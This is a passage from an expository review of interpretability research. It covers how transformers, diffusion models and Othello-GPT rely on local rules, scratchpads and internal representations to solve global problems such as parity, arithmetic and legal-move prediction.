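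The gap shows up in other global problems too. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) trained transformers on small inputs, then allowed them a few more examples as the inputs grew, in proportion to the logarithm of the input size. Sorting carried over to larger inputs, but shortest paths and minimum cuts (the cheapest sets of links whose removal disconnects two points) did not, even in some very deep transformers. The paper's limit on what transformers tend to learn would allow both problems, so it doesn't explain these failures.

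### Writing the steps down

With a scratchpad, the network no longer has to produce the answer in one go. Abbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scratchpad. An agnostic scratchpad gives the network room to write but no examples of what to write, and the training signal comes only from the final answer. This does not break the barrier on the three-strand task, where their theorem extends to agnostic scratchpads of any polynomial length. They conjecture that the same is true in general.

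With an educated scratchpad, the training examples include the right intermediate steps. To find the parity of the first half of a string, the network writes the running parity after each bit. Each new entry depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the globality degree falls from N/2 to 2. With these steps, a small transformer learned the parity of the first 200 bits of a 400-bit string. For the rings, the steps follow the edges from one of the queried points until they reach the other or return to the start. If the edges include a→x, x→q and q→a, a network that starts at a writes a, x, q, a and answers that the other point is not on this ring. The globality degree is now 3, and the model learned the task easily as n grew.

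But a network can learn a fixed number of steps along with the steps themselves. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on graphs of 24 points in which the answer always took 6 steps. It reached perfect accuracy on these graphs but failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12 steps.

The inductive scratchpad fixes this by limiting the network's input to the question and the latest state each time it writes a new state. Position numbering also restarts each time, so the tenth step has the same form as the second. The network therefore only has to learn the rule for a single step, and it handled the 12-step graphs.

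This also helped with longer inputs. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, networks could find the parity of strings of 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random start. When adding numbers, they went from 10 digits in training to 18 with one format, and from 4 to 26 with another. Both formats require unusual inputs, with blank spaces scattered between the digits in the first and random characters in front of each number in the second.

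The format of the written steps may also matter in principle. With enough written steps, a transformer can represent any computation. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) shows that a transformer with the usual position codes and a fixed set of symbols is again confined to TC⁰, even with a chain of thought, if it must learn a method that carries over to longer inputs. The limit disappears if the set of symbols can grow with the input. The paper's construction adds signpost tokens to the written steps, and similar formatting improved results on problems known to be hard for transformers.

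### Rings and mazes as pictures

Lotfi and colleagues drew the rings as images, with the points placed on an invisible circle. To compare them with ordinary photographs, they took a vision transformer already trained extensively on internet images, then trained and tested it with a random share of the patches in every picture hidden. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the model still did well with 90 percent of the patches hidden. On rings with 12 points in total, it learned nothing once 30 percent of the patches were hidden. A perfect solver could sometimes answer from what remained, so the 30 percent figure partly reflects the limits of this model. Without the earlier training, the model could not learn the rings even from complete pictures.

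In further tests, models with 22 million to 632 million parameters trained on a million examples of each task. None did better than chance when it had to predict only the answer. When the models also had to produce a sketch, such as the image with one ring coloured in, the large enough ones learned to handle 24 points.

Although the models only ever saw finished sketches, they learned the colouring gradually. Early in training, a model coloured just the point where the colouring always starts. Later it added the two neighbours, then roughly two more points at a time. In mazes, the colour spread outward from the starting square. The first few points are easy to colour from local evidence, and once the model can colour them, the next ones become easy too.

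As with text, an inductive version that drew one frame at a time, using only the previous frame, did better on harder examples. On mazes with longer routes than in training, it was 99.8 percent accurate, compared with 54.4 percent for models that drew the finished sketch at once.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini on pictures of rings with ten points, without letting them run code. All scored between 48 and 52 percent, though newer models may do better.

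### When experience comes in small pieces

In all these tasks, somebody supplied the intermediate steps. Ordinary text contains few worked solutions to ring puzzles, yet language models often do better when they write out their reasoning. *Why think step by step?* (Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman, 2023) suggests that this is because most experience is local, meaning that we see things together only when they strongly influence each other.

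Suppose a learner has records of rain and wet roads, and separate records of wet roads and slow traffic, but none that mention both rain and traffic. It rains on half of all days. The road is wet on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones. Traffic is slow on 80 percent of days with a wet road and 20 percent of days with a dry one. A learner that directly estimates how likely slow traffic is when it rains can only use the overall rate of 50 percent. A learner that first estimates whether the road is wet gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is correct if rain slows traffic only by wetting the road.

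Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for an idealised learner when the variables form a chain and each record covers only neighbouring variables. They also trained language models on samples from larger networks, each showing only some of the variables. Writing out intermediate variables helped the models estimate relations between variables that had never appeared together in training, but only when the samples grouped variables that influenced each other. Learning from these local samples and reasoning through the steps took much less data than learning from samples that contained every variable.

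Here, local rules combine into an answer that no single record contains. This works because the records overlap, with the road appearing in both.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Current reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and leaves the steps to the model. This training resembles the agnostic scratchpad, which fails on the three-strand task. But *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can work if some of the training examples are easy.

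The task has two separate chains of n points. The model receives all the links and a starting point, then writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward only if that end is on the chain where it started. The model is a single-layer transformer with simplified attention. It begins with a slight preference for following links forwards, which stands in for earlier training.

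If a fixed share of the examples start within a few steps of the end of the chain, the model learns to follow the links one by one in time polynomial in n, and then handles any starting point. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

An untrained model sometimes jumps to the other chain. On a long walk it will probably do so at some point, after which it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so making each step slightly better has almost no effect on the reward. If it starts one step from the end, a better step immediately earns more. The three-strand task has no such easy examples, so the two results are compatible.

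Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. When all training problems had the full difficulty of 15, the model solved 52.9 percent of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 percent. When the mixture stopped at difficulty 10, the model still solved 91.6 percent of the problems at difficulty 15.

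Ran-Milo and colleagues examined 100 correct solutions to a version of the problem in which the variables formed a single chain, using another language model to label the steps. In 98 of them, the trained model traced the chain back from the variable in question and then computed the values forwards. Nobody had shown it this method during reinforcement learning. Training only on very easy problems also failed, and the researchers do not yet know the smallest mixture that would be enough.

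## Do image generators and language models get by on local rules?

Researchers designed the ring puzzles so that a few tokens give no information about the answer. Most pictures and sums are easier. In a photograph, one pixel's colour is a good predictor of the next pixel's, and in a sum, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the answer. Researchers have analysed how networks handle both, and local rules explain much of what they found, including some of the networks' mistakes.

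### Turning noise into a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, researchers take a picture, shrink its pixel values towards zero, add random noise and have a network predict the clean picture. The noise ranges from faint grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts from static, has the network predict a clean picture, moves the pixels slightly towards that prediction, and repeats until no noise is left.

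For a given set of training pictures y₁, …, yₙ, there is an exact formula for the best possible guess, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error. For a noisy picture x it is

D(x) = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖x − a yᵢ‖² / 2σ² ).

Here a is the factor by which the pictures have shrunk, and σ is the strength of the noise. The guess is an average of the training pictures, each weighted by how likely it is that x came from it.

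Suppose the pictures have only one pixel, and the training set contains a black one (−1) and a white one (+1). If we ignore the shrinking, the white picture gets a weight of 60 percent for a noisy pixel with the value 0.2 when σ is 1, 83 percent when σ is 0.5, and 99.8 percent when σ is 0.25. As the noise decreases, a single training picture gets nearly all the weight, and the pixels become a copy of it.

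A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training pictures. Real diffusion models regularly produce new pictures, so their networks' guesses must fall short of the best guess in a way that makes this possible.

### A mosaic of patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks. At each step, a pixel's new value depends only on a patch of the picture around it. The network also can't tell where in the picture a patch lies, except near the edges, because a convolution layer applies the same rule everywhere.

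They then worked out the best guess that a network with these two limits could make. The formula is much like the earlier one, but it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of that size in the training set, wherever it appears, and averages the pixels at the centres of those patches. Anyone with the training pictures can run it without a trained network.

The second limit alone would allow only shifted copies of the training pictures. New pictures are possible because, as the noise clears, each pixel settles on one training patch, and distant pixels can settle on patches from different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel ends up with exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings.

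Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. A finished picture can be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Horizontal stripes two pixels thick qualify, because each patch has six pixels of the centre's colour and three of the other, but stripes one pixel thick don't, because those numbers are reversed. The number of possible new pictures grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

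To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used two standard convolutional designs, ResNet and U-Net, and four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, faces, and a mixture of animals and vehicles called CIFAR10. An r² of 1 would mean that the formula accounts for all the variation in the network's pixels. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the design and the collection. The formula for whole pictures did far worse.

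That is a demanding test, because the theory has to predict individual pictures, many of them unlike anything in the training set. However, the theory takes the patch size at each noise level from the trained networks and does not explain it. Patches are large at first, when the noise hides everything but broad shapes, and shrink as the noise clears.

The edges of a picture matter because convolutional networks usually surround it with zeros, and a patch that includes some of those zeros contains information about its position. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, networks trained on handwritten digits produced images that looked more like texture than digits, as the theory predicted.

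### Trousers with three legs

The networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms or shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same mistakes when given the same starting noise.

In the last stages, when fine shapes emerge, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Two parts of the picture ten pixels apart may each turn into a trouser leg, because neither patch contains any information about the total number of legs. Getting that number right is a global problem, and by this stage the network's rules are too local to solve it. The same explanation may apply to hands with six fingers, once a well-known sign of AI pictures, though Kamb and Ganguli tested it only on low-resolution images of clothes.

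Attention lets a network relate distant parts of a picture directly, which breaks the theory's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with a publicly available U-Net trained on CIFAR10 that had attention layers. Over 100 pictures, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the whole-picture formula.

In the largest group of these pictures, the formula produced a loose mosaic, and the network produced a recognisable object with similar colours in the same places. The network had sharpened the object's outline and smoothed the background. Attention seems to turn a locally plausible draft into a picture that makes sense as a whole, but Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative account of how. Their theory covers even less of the large commercial generators, which rely on attention and work on compressed versions of pictures.

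### Is the locality in the network or in the pictures?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small patches to the design of the network. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that transformers also generate new pictures, though they have no such built-in limit. Even a U-Net can usually use the whole picture. If a network that could use distant pixels mostly doesn't use them, that may be because they are of little use.

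A case with two pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose each pixel's true value varies around zero with a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. If the pixels are unrelated, the best linear guess at the first pixel's true value is half its noisy value, and it doesn't use the second pixel. If their correlation is 0.9, the best linear guess is 0.37 times the first noisy value plus 0.28 times the second, because the second is another noisy reading of nearly the same value. In varied photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. The best linear rule therefore relies mainly on nearby pixels, even though nobody built that in.

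Engineers call this rule a Wiener filter. For a full picture, it first splits the pixels' variation into independent patterns, known as principal components. It then multiplies the strength of each pattern by

λ² / (λ² + σ²),

where λ² is how much that pattern varies across the training set and σ² is the variance of the noise. Patterns that stand out from the noise pass through almost unchanged, and the filter suppresses the rest.

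Lukoianov and colleagues measured which input pixels affect a given output pixel in trained networks of different designs, and found that the pattern closely matched the filter. These pixels formed a compact patch on CIFAR10 but not on a collection of centred portraits, where a pixel in one eye depended on pixels in the other because people's eyes tend to match.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers edited the training pictures, too slightly for anyone to see, so that chosen distant pixels varied together. A network trained on the edited pictures then used those distant pixels, whatever shape they formed. The predictions of Kamb and Ganguli's formula also improved when the researchers replaced its square patches with regions calculated from the training data. Even the plain Wiener filter predicted the trained networks' outputs at least as well as the earlier patch formulas did.

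In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues still allow that the design affects the quality of the pictures. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) show how large that effect can be. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, made new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four shrinking stages, which let each output pixel draw on a larger area, mostly copied its training pictures, and a version with two made badly distorted faces. A version with fewer channels (less room for information at each position) made blurred faces, although each output pixel could draw on the same area as in the standard version.

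All the variants used the same data, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences. The size of the area can't either, since a network with the standard area produced the blurred faces. Levine and Weiss also applied a different kind of formula to small patches, and it failed to produce good new pictures. They conclude that a diffusion model works only if its design biases suit the pictures it must make. But they used just 1,000 faces, which makes copying unusually easy, and they judged many of the results by eye.

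The two positions can be reconciled, because correlations in the data determine which distant pixels are useful and the network's design determines how well it can use them. Finding a local rule in a network doesn't prove that the network couldn't have learned anything else. Training will favour a local rule wherever it gives nearly the best guess on average, and occasional errors such as a third trouser leg barely change that average.

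### Arithmetic by vote

Arithmetic seems less suited to rules of thumb, since schoolchildren learn an exact procedure for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They had the models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300, without writing anything before the answer. None had received special training in arithmetic.

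The researchers first used activation patching to locate the parts of the network involved. They swapped one component's activity on "226 − 68 =" for its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, a few attention components copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Multi-layer perceptrons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside these components with average activity, the right answer kept 96 percent of its relative score.

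They then went down to single neurons. A neuron in a multi-layer perceptron is active to some degree, and the more active it is, the more it raises the scores of certain answers and lowers those of others. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of the model's performance. Most of them followed simple rules:

- Some respond to a range, such as subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.
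- Others respond to a remainder, such as numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5.
- Some respond to a digit pattern, such as results with a 5 in the tens place.
- A few respond when the two numbers are equal, which in a subtraction makes the answer 0.

A few rules together can give the answer to 226 − 68, even though no single one does. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Then 168 and 155 each have their scores raised twice, and only 158 has its score raised three times.

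Nikankin and colleagues used an automated comparison to match 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one rule. To test the rules, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. This reduced accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and reduced it less on other problems. Several kinds of rule support each answer, so the model can often still answer correctly without one of them.

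In a second test, the researchers took one problem at a time and silenced neurons from all the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The researchers could work out which neurons a model needed for a problem from the numbers in the problem alone, which is strong evidence that the model uses these rules to solve it.

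How well the rules work depends greatly on the model. These are the percentages of problems each one answered correctly:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The division scores of the two weaker models overstate how well they can divide, because the models had to give only the whole-number part of each result, which is 0 in half of the problems.

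Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. The neurons gave the right answer less support on those problems because they responded weakly, or not at all, when their rules should have applied. The difference in support was small, so it explains only part of the failures.

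Nikankin and colleagues checked whether the rules were left over from an early stage of training, before the model learned a better method. They used copies of Pythia that its developers had published from throughout its training. The earliest copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well already relied on rules of this kind, and later training gradually added more. The researchers found no sign of a different method at any stage.

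The study has two limits. People chose which types of rule to look for, so an unfamiliar but orderly method might look like a collection of separate rules. The models also receive a number such as 226 as a single token, not as the separate digits that the school method uses. A model that receives one digit at a time might learn a different method.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes a sum. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose components are easier to interpret, then mapped which components influenced which on the way to an answer. The substitute only approximates the original, so they checked parts of such maps by intervening in the model itself.

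For 36 + 59, the map had two parallel paths. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to favour answers somewhere in the nineties. The other used only the last digits, and contained a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. The same last-digit component was active in texts without a plus sign, such as a journal reference whose year the model could work out from the volume number.

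When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Nothing in the map corresponded to carrying a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of calculating during training. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the calculation.

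So a model's explanation, given after the answer, is poor evidence of the method it used. But steps written in a scratchpad before the answer can be part of the calculation. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used the carried 1 to get the answer. Whether it did would still need testing, for example by changing the written 1 to a 0 and checking whether the answer changes.

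### Numbers on dials

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more orderly account, in which three mid-sized language models store numbers on a generalised helix. In an ordinary helix, such as a spiral staircase, position depends on height and on an angle that repeats with every turn. Here, a number has one "height" that grows with its size and several angles that repeat at different intervals, such as every 10 and every 100.

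Each angle works like the hand of a dial. On a dial that goes round once every 10 units, each unit is 36 degrees. The hand reaches 36 after three full turns and another 216 degrees, and 59 after five full turns and another 324 degrees. Adding 216 and 324 gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position for 5. This is the last digit of the sum, found without any carrying. On a dial for 100 units, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees is the position for 95.

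A network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so it has to combine them with a formula such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The paper calls this method the Clock algorithm. The models could in principle add the two heights instead, but the paper conjectures that the dials are more accurate, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. In preliminary tests, GPT-J recorded the heights so noisily that it would have been considerably less accurate if it had relied only on adding them.

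Nikankin and colleagues also examined GPT-J and found a bag of heuristics. That description and the Clock algorithm may both be correct. A neuron that is most active when the 10-unit dial points to 5 will look like a rule for sums ending in 5, and a neuron that responds to the height will look like a rule for a range. The heuristics' votes could then be the last stage of the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence that models use such repeating features when they add, but considered them one part of a larger mechanism that also covers the other operations.

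### When does a bag of rules become an exact method?

Two paths like those in Claude can together produce an exact sum. If the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is right, only one answer fits. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer is 95, because 95 is closer to 92 than 85 is. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead.

Dials make the method exact over a wider range. Neighbouring numbers on the 100-unit dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so reading it alone takes great precision. But once the 10-unit dial gives the last digit, the remaining candidates are 10 units, or 36 degrees, apart, and an error of up to 18 degrees doesn't change the answer. A 1,000-unit dial would give the hundreds in the same way, which is why old electricity meters have a row of dials.

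The school method still has the advantage of working on numbers of any length, because it repeats a single step for every digit. A network that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers and parameters, so its method can be exact only up to some size. Within that size, a complete set of local rules and an exact algorithm may be the same thing. A set of rules is a mere bag of heuristics when it has gaps, where a rule should apply but doesn't.

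The simplest way to test this is to run every sum within a range and look for gaps. This is quick for a range such as 0 to 300, which has only 90,601 pairs of whole numbers. If a component for "6 and 9" belongs to an exact method, it should respond to every pair with those endings, including unusual ones. The failures that Nikankin and colleagues examined in Llama3-8B are evidence against an exact method in that model, though noise in an otherwise exact method could look similar.

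The kind of mistake is also informative. An answer of 85 for 36 + 59 could come from a poor rough estimate or from forgetting to carry the 1, as a child might. The sum 31 + 54 can distinguish the two. It involves no carrying, so a forgotten carry can't explain an answer of 95 instead of the correct 85. A rough estimate of 91 would produce that error, because 91 is closer to 95 than to 85.

The most direct test would be to take the last-digit activity from a sum that ends in 4 and insert it while the model computes 36 + 59. If the two paths are as separate as the map suggests, the answer should become 94. If many overlapping rules also contribute to the last digit, the change should often fail, because the remaining neurons still support the 5. Researchers would have to repeat the swap on thousands of sums to distinguish a general method from one that works only for a few familiar ones.

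*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes related swaps between problems, exchanging the activity for one of the numbers or for the plus or minus sign. It concludes that work so far has not produced a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. The studies above also used models older than today's leading ones, which may add differently.

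## Does a network trained on Othello moves have a model of the board?

Many methods give the same sum, so it is hard to know what to look for inside a network that adds. A board game is easier to study because there is exactly one position after every move, and researchers can check whether the network represents it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every trapped disc changes colour.

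The studies below label the rows A to H and the columns 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays E3, the disc on E4 turns black, and if White replies with D3, the disc on D4 turns white. The middle of the board then looks like this:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | | | | | |
| D | | white | white | white | |
| E | | black | black | black | |

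Black can now play any square from C2 to C6. If the disc on E4 were white, only C3 and C5 would be legal. The written record of this game is just "E3, D3". It doesn't include the discs' colours, which can change many times. Predicting legal moves from such a record is a global problem because whether a move is legal may depend on flips throughout the game.

### Reading the board and editing it

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters to predict the next move in Othello games. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to learn. The network, Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are occupied at the start. The researchers did not give it the rules or any information about how the squares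 are arranged.

In games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that open with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, still made an illegal prediction only 0.02 percent of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. The best probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

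Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains why these probes did not convince her. If the activations contained only a compressed list of moves, a probe with an extra layer might itself compute the colours from that list.

Another question was whether the network used the information. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li imagines a crow that hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. Someone then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. To test whether the crow relies on the seeds, that person can rearrange them and listen for a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

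Li and colleagues did the equivalent with the network by adjusting its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers also use information from before the edit. Then they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. If they had turned E4 white in the position above and the network's top two moves were C2 and C3, that would count as two errors, because C2 is illegal and C5 is missing.

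Over 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors. It could not have learned responses to these positions from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from an internal board.

### Mine and yours

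The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent.

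A black disc is "mine" when it is Black's turn and "yours" when it is White's. A probe that computes a weighted sum can't convert "mine" to "black", because it would have to reverse its output after every move. Using the relative labels helps the network because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. A move is legal if it is on an empty square next to a straight, unbroken line of one or more "yours" discs that ends in a "mine" disc.

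Editing the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10.

This result changed Mitchell's mind about the evidence. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* later repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board.

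In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the network holds a second copy of the board. They deleted the directions that their linear probes used in one of the later layers, then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were right a third of the time, no better than guessing at random among three answers. That layer seems to have no second copy that a linear probe could read.

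Othello-GPT therefore represents the board state, and its predictions depend on that representation. These experiments do not show that it has a transition model, because listing the legal moves doesn't require predicting the board after each one.

### A rule for one column

The probes also don't show how the network computes the colours. In 2024, students in a training programme Nanda created examined Othello-GPT neuron by neuron. They concluded that it probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

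Their best-understood example is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (also called "yours"). A4 is at the top edge of the board, and the other three squares are directly below it. A disc placed there often traps discs further down the column, which then take the colour of the player who just moved. For the next player, those discs are "theirs".

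But the move may have trapped discs along the top row or a diagonal instead, so the rule can be wrong. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note on this neuron, examines the moment when A4 was played in each of 50 games:

- In 37 games, both B4 and C4 were "theirs" after the move, as the rule assumes.
- In 6 games, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive.
- In 7 games, B4 or C4 was "mine", and the neuron was active anyway, which pushed the internal board towards the wrong answer.

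The note also traces how the network checks whether B4 is occupied. The check doesn't require the colours of the discs, since a square stays occupied once somebody has played there. Three attention components in layer 0 pass on whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. If it doesn't, another neuron becomes active and suppresses neuron 421.

In all seven games where the rule was wrong, later layers had corrected the mistake on the internal board by layer 4. In one game, the probe read C4 as "theirs" at layer 2, gave no clear result at layer 3 and correctly read "mine" at layer 4.

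Neuron 421 applies its rule only in its own column. Even there, in the one case measured in the note, the rule accounted for only 20 to 25 percent of the shift towards "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. Two other neurons that push squares below A4 in the same direction also contributed. This is good evidence that local rules help build the network's model of the board, but a single worked example can't show that they account for all of it.

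### From the board to legal moves

The students had broader evidence for how the network uses the board. A pattern that makes a move legal is an empty square, then a line of "theirs", then a "mine". The corner square A1 has 18 such patterns, because the line can run in three directions and contain one to six trapped discs. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

The students found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for a single square with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. (An F1 score of 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.) One such neuron, described in *othello gpt 1* (2025), is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and it raises the score of F2 as a legal move. In layers 4 to 6, neurons of this kind covered 75.2 percent of the 1,036 patterns, or 90.6 percent when the threshold was lowered to 0.9.

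Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percent and hardly affected other moves. This small effect makes sense if several neurons support the same move, as with the arithmetic neurons in larger models. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percent. Othello-GPT learned from random games, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The students suggested that the last layer lowers a move's probability when it would otherwise be too high.

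Other neurons respond to how far the game has gone, regardless of which moves were played. This is another useful local rule because some squares, such as the corners, are rarely legal early in the game.

The network may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because an empty square is more likely to be legal late in the game. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in the second half of games. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions averaged 0.11 errors with the edit and 1.99 without it, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

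### How much do short rules explain?

The students found many of their neurons by looking for patterns they already had in mind. Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is F3 theirs?" Each prediction could use up to four questions.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced well-explained neurons throughout whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, its performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

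A more precise test used two patterns for each square, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. The researchers switched off all the neurons whose trees matched one pattern. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points in positions where that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points where only the other pattern was present.

The contrast was greater for large drops. When the 12 squares next to the starting discs are excluded, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 percent of the targeted positions and 0.76 percent of the others. The rules therefore identify neurons that have specific effects. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms remain unidentified.

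More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short tree. Some may follow longer rules, since a pattern with three trapped discs involves five squares and each tree was limited to four questions. Others may not follow rules of this kind. Singh and colleagues cite Jim Maar's 2025 description of "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership across the board from one move to later ones. They regard these circuits as explicitly not rule-based, so a bag of heuristics is probably an incomplete description of the network.

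### Why the network can't simply update its board

A person who heard the moves called out would keep a single board and update it after every move. That short algorithm always gives the right position, so it may seem odd that the network didn't learn it.

A transformer with 8 layers, like Othello-GPT, cannot track the board through a whole game by computing each position from the one before. At each layer, attention can use only what earlier layers have computed, including for earlier moves, so each new position needs another layer. Othello-GPT's layers are numbered 0 to 7. If the board after move 10 is finished in layer 5, layer 6 can use it to compute the board after move 11, and layer 7 can do the same for move 12, but no layer is left for move 13. Nanda and colleagues note that this method would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

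One reader of the students' findings concluded that while the network is working out the current colours, it can use only partly computed boards from earlier moves, not finished ones. Such partial information could include a guess that is "probably right, according to some rules of thumb". The reader also doubted that a general rule would save much, since the network would still have to apply it separately to every square in the same pass.

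This argument rules out updating the board one move at a time, but there may be shorter methods. Ye and colleagues showed that transformers can trace a chain of links in a graph using far fewer layers than the chain has links. It is an open question whether Othello's flips allow a similar shortcut. A scratchpad would also remove the obstacle, since the network could write out the board after every move. The local rules in Othello-GPT are therefore weak evidence about what a network would learn if it could reuse its own results.

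### One board for several games

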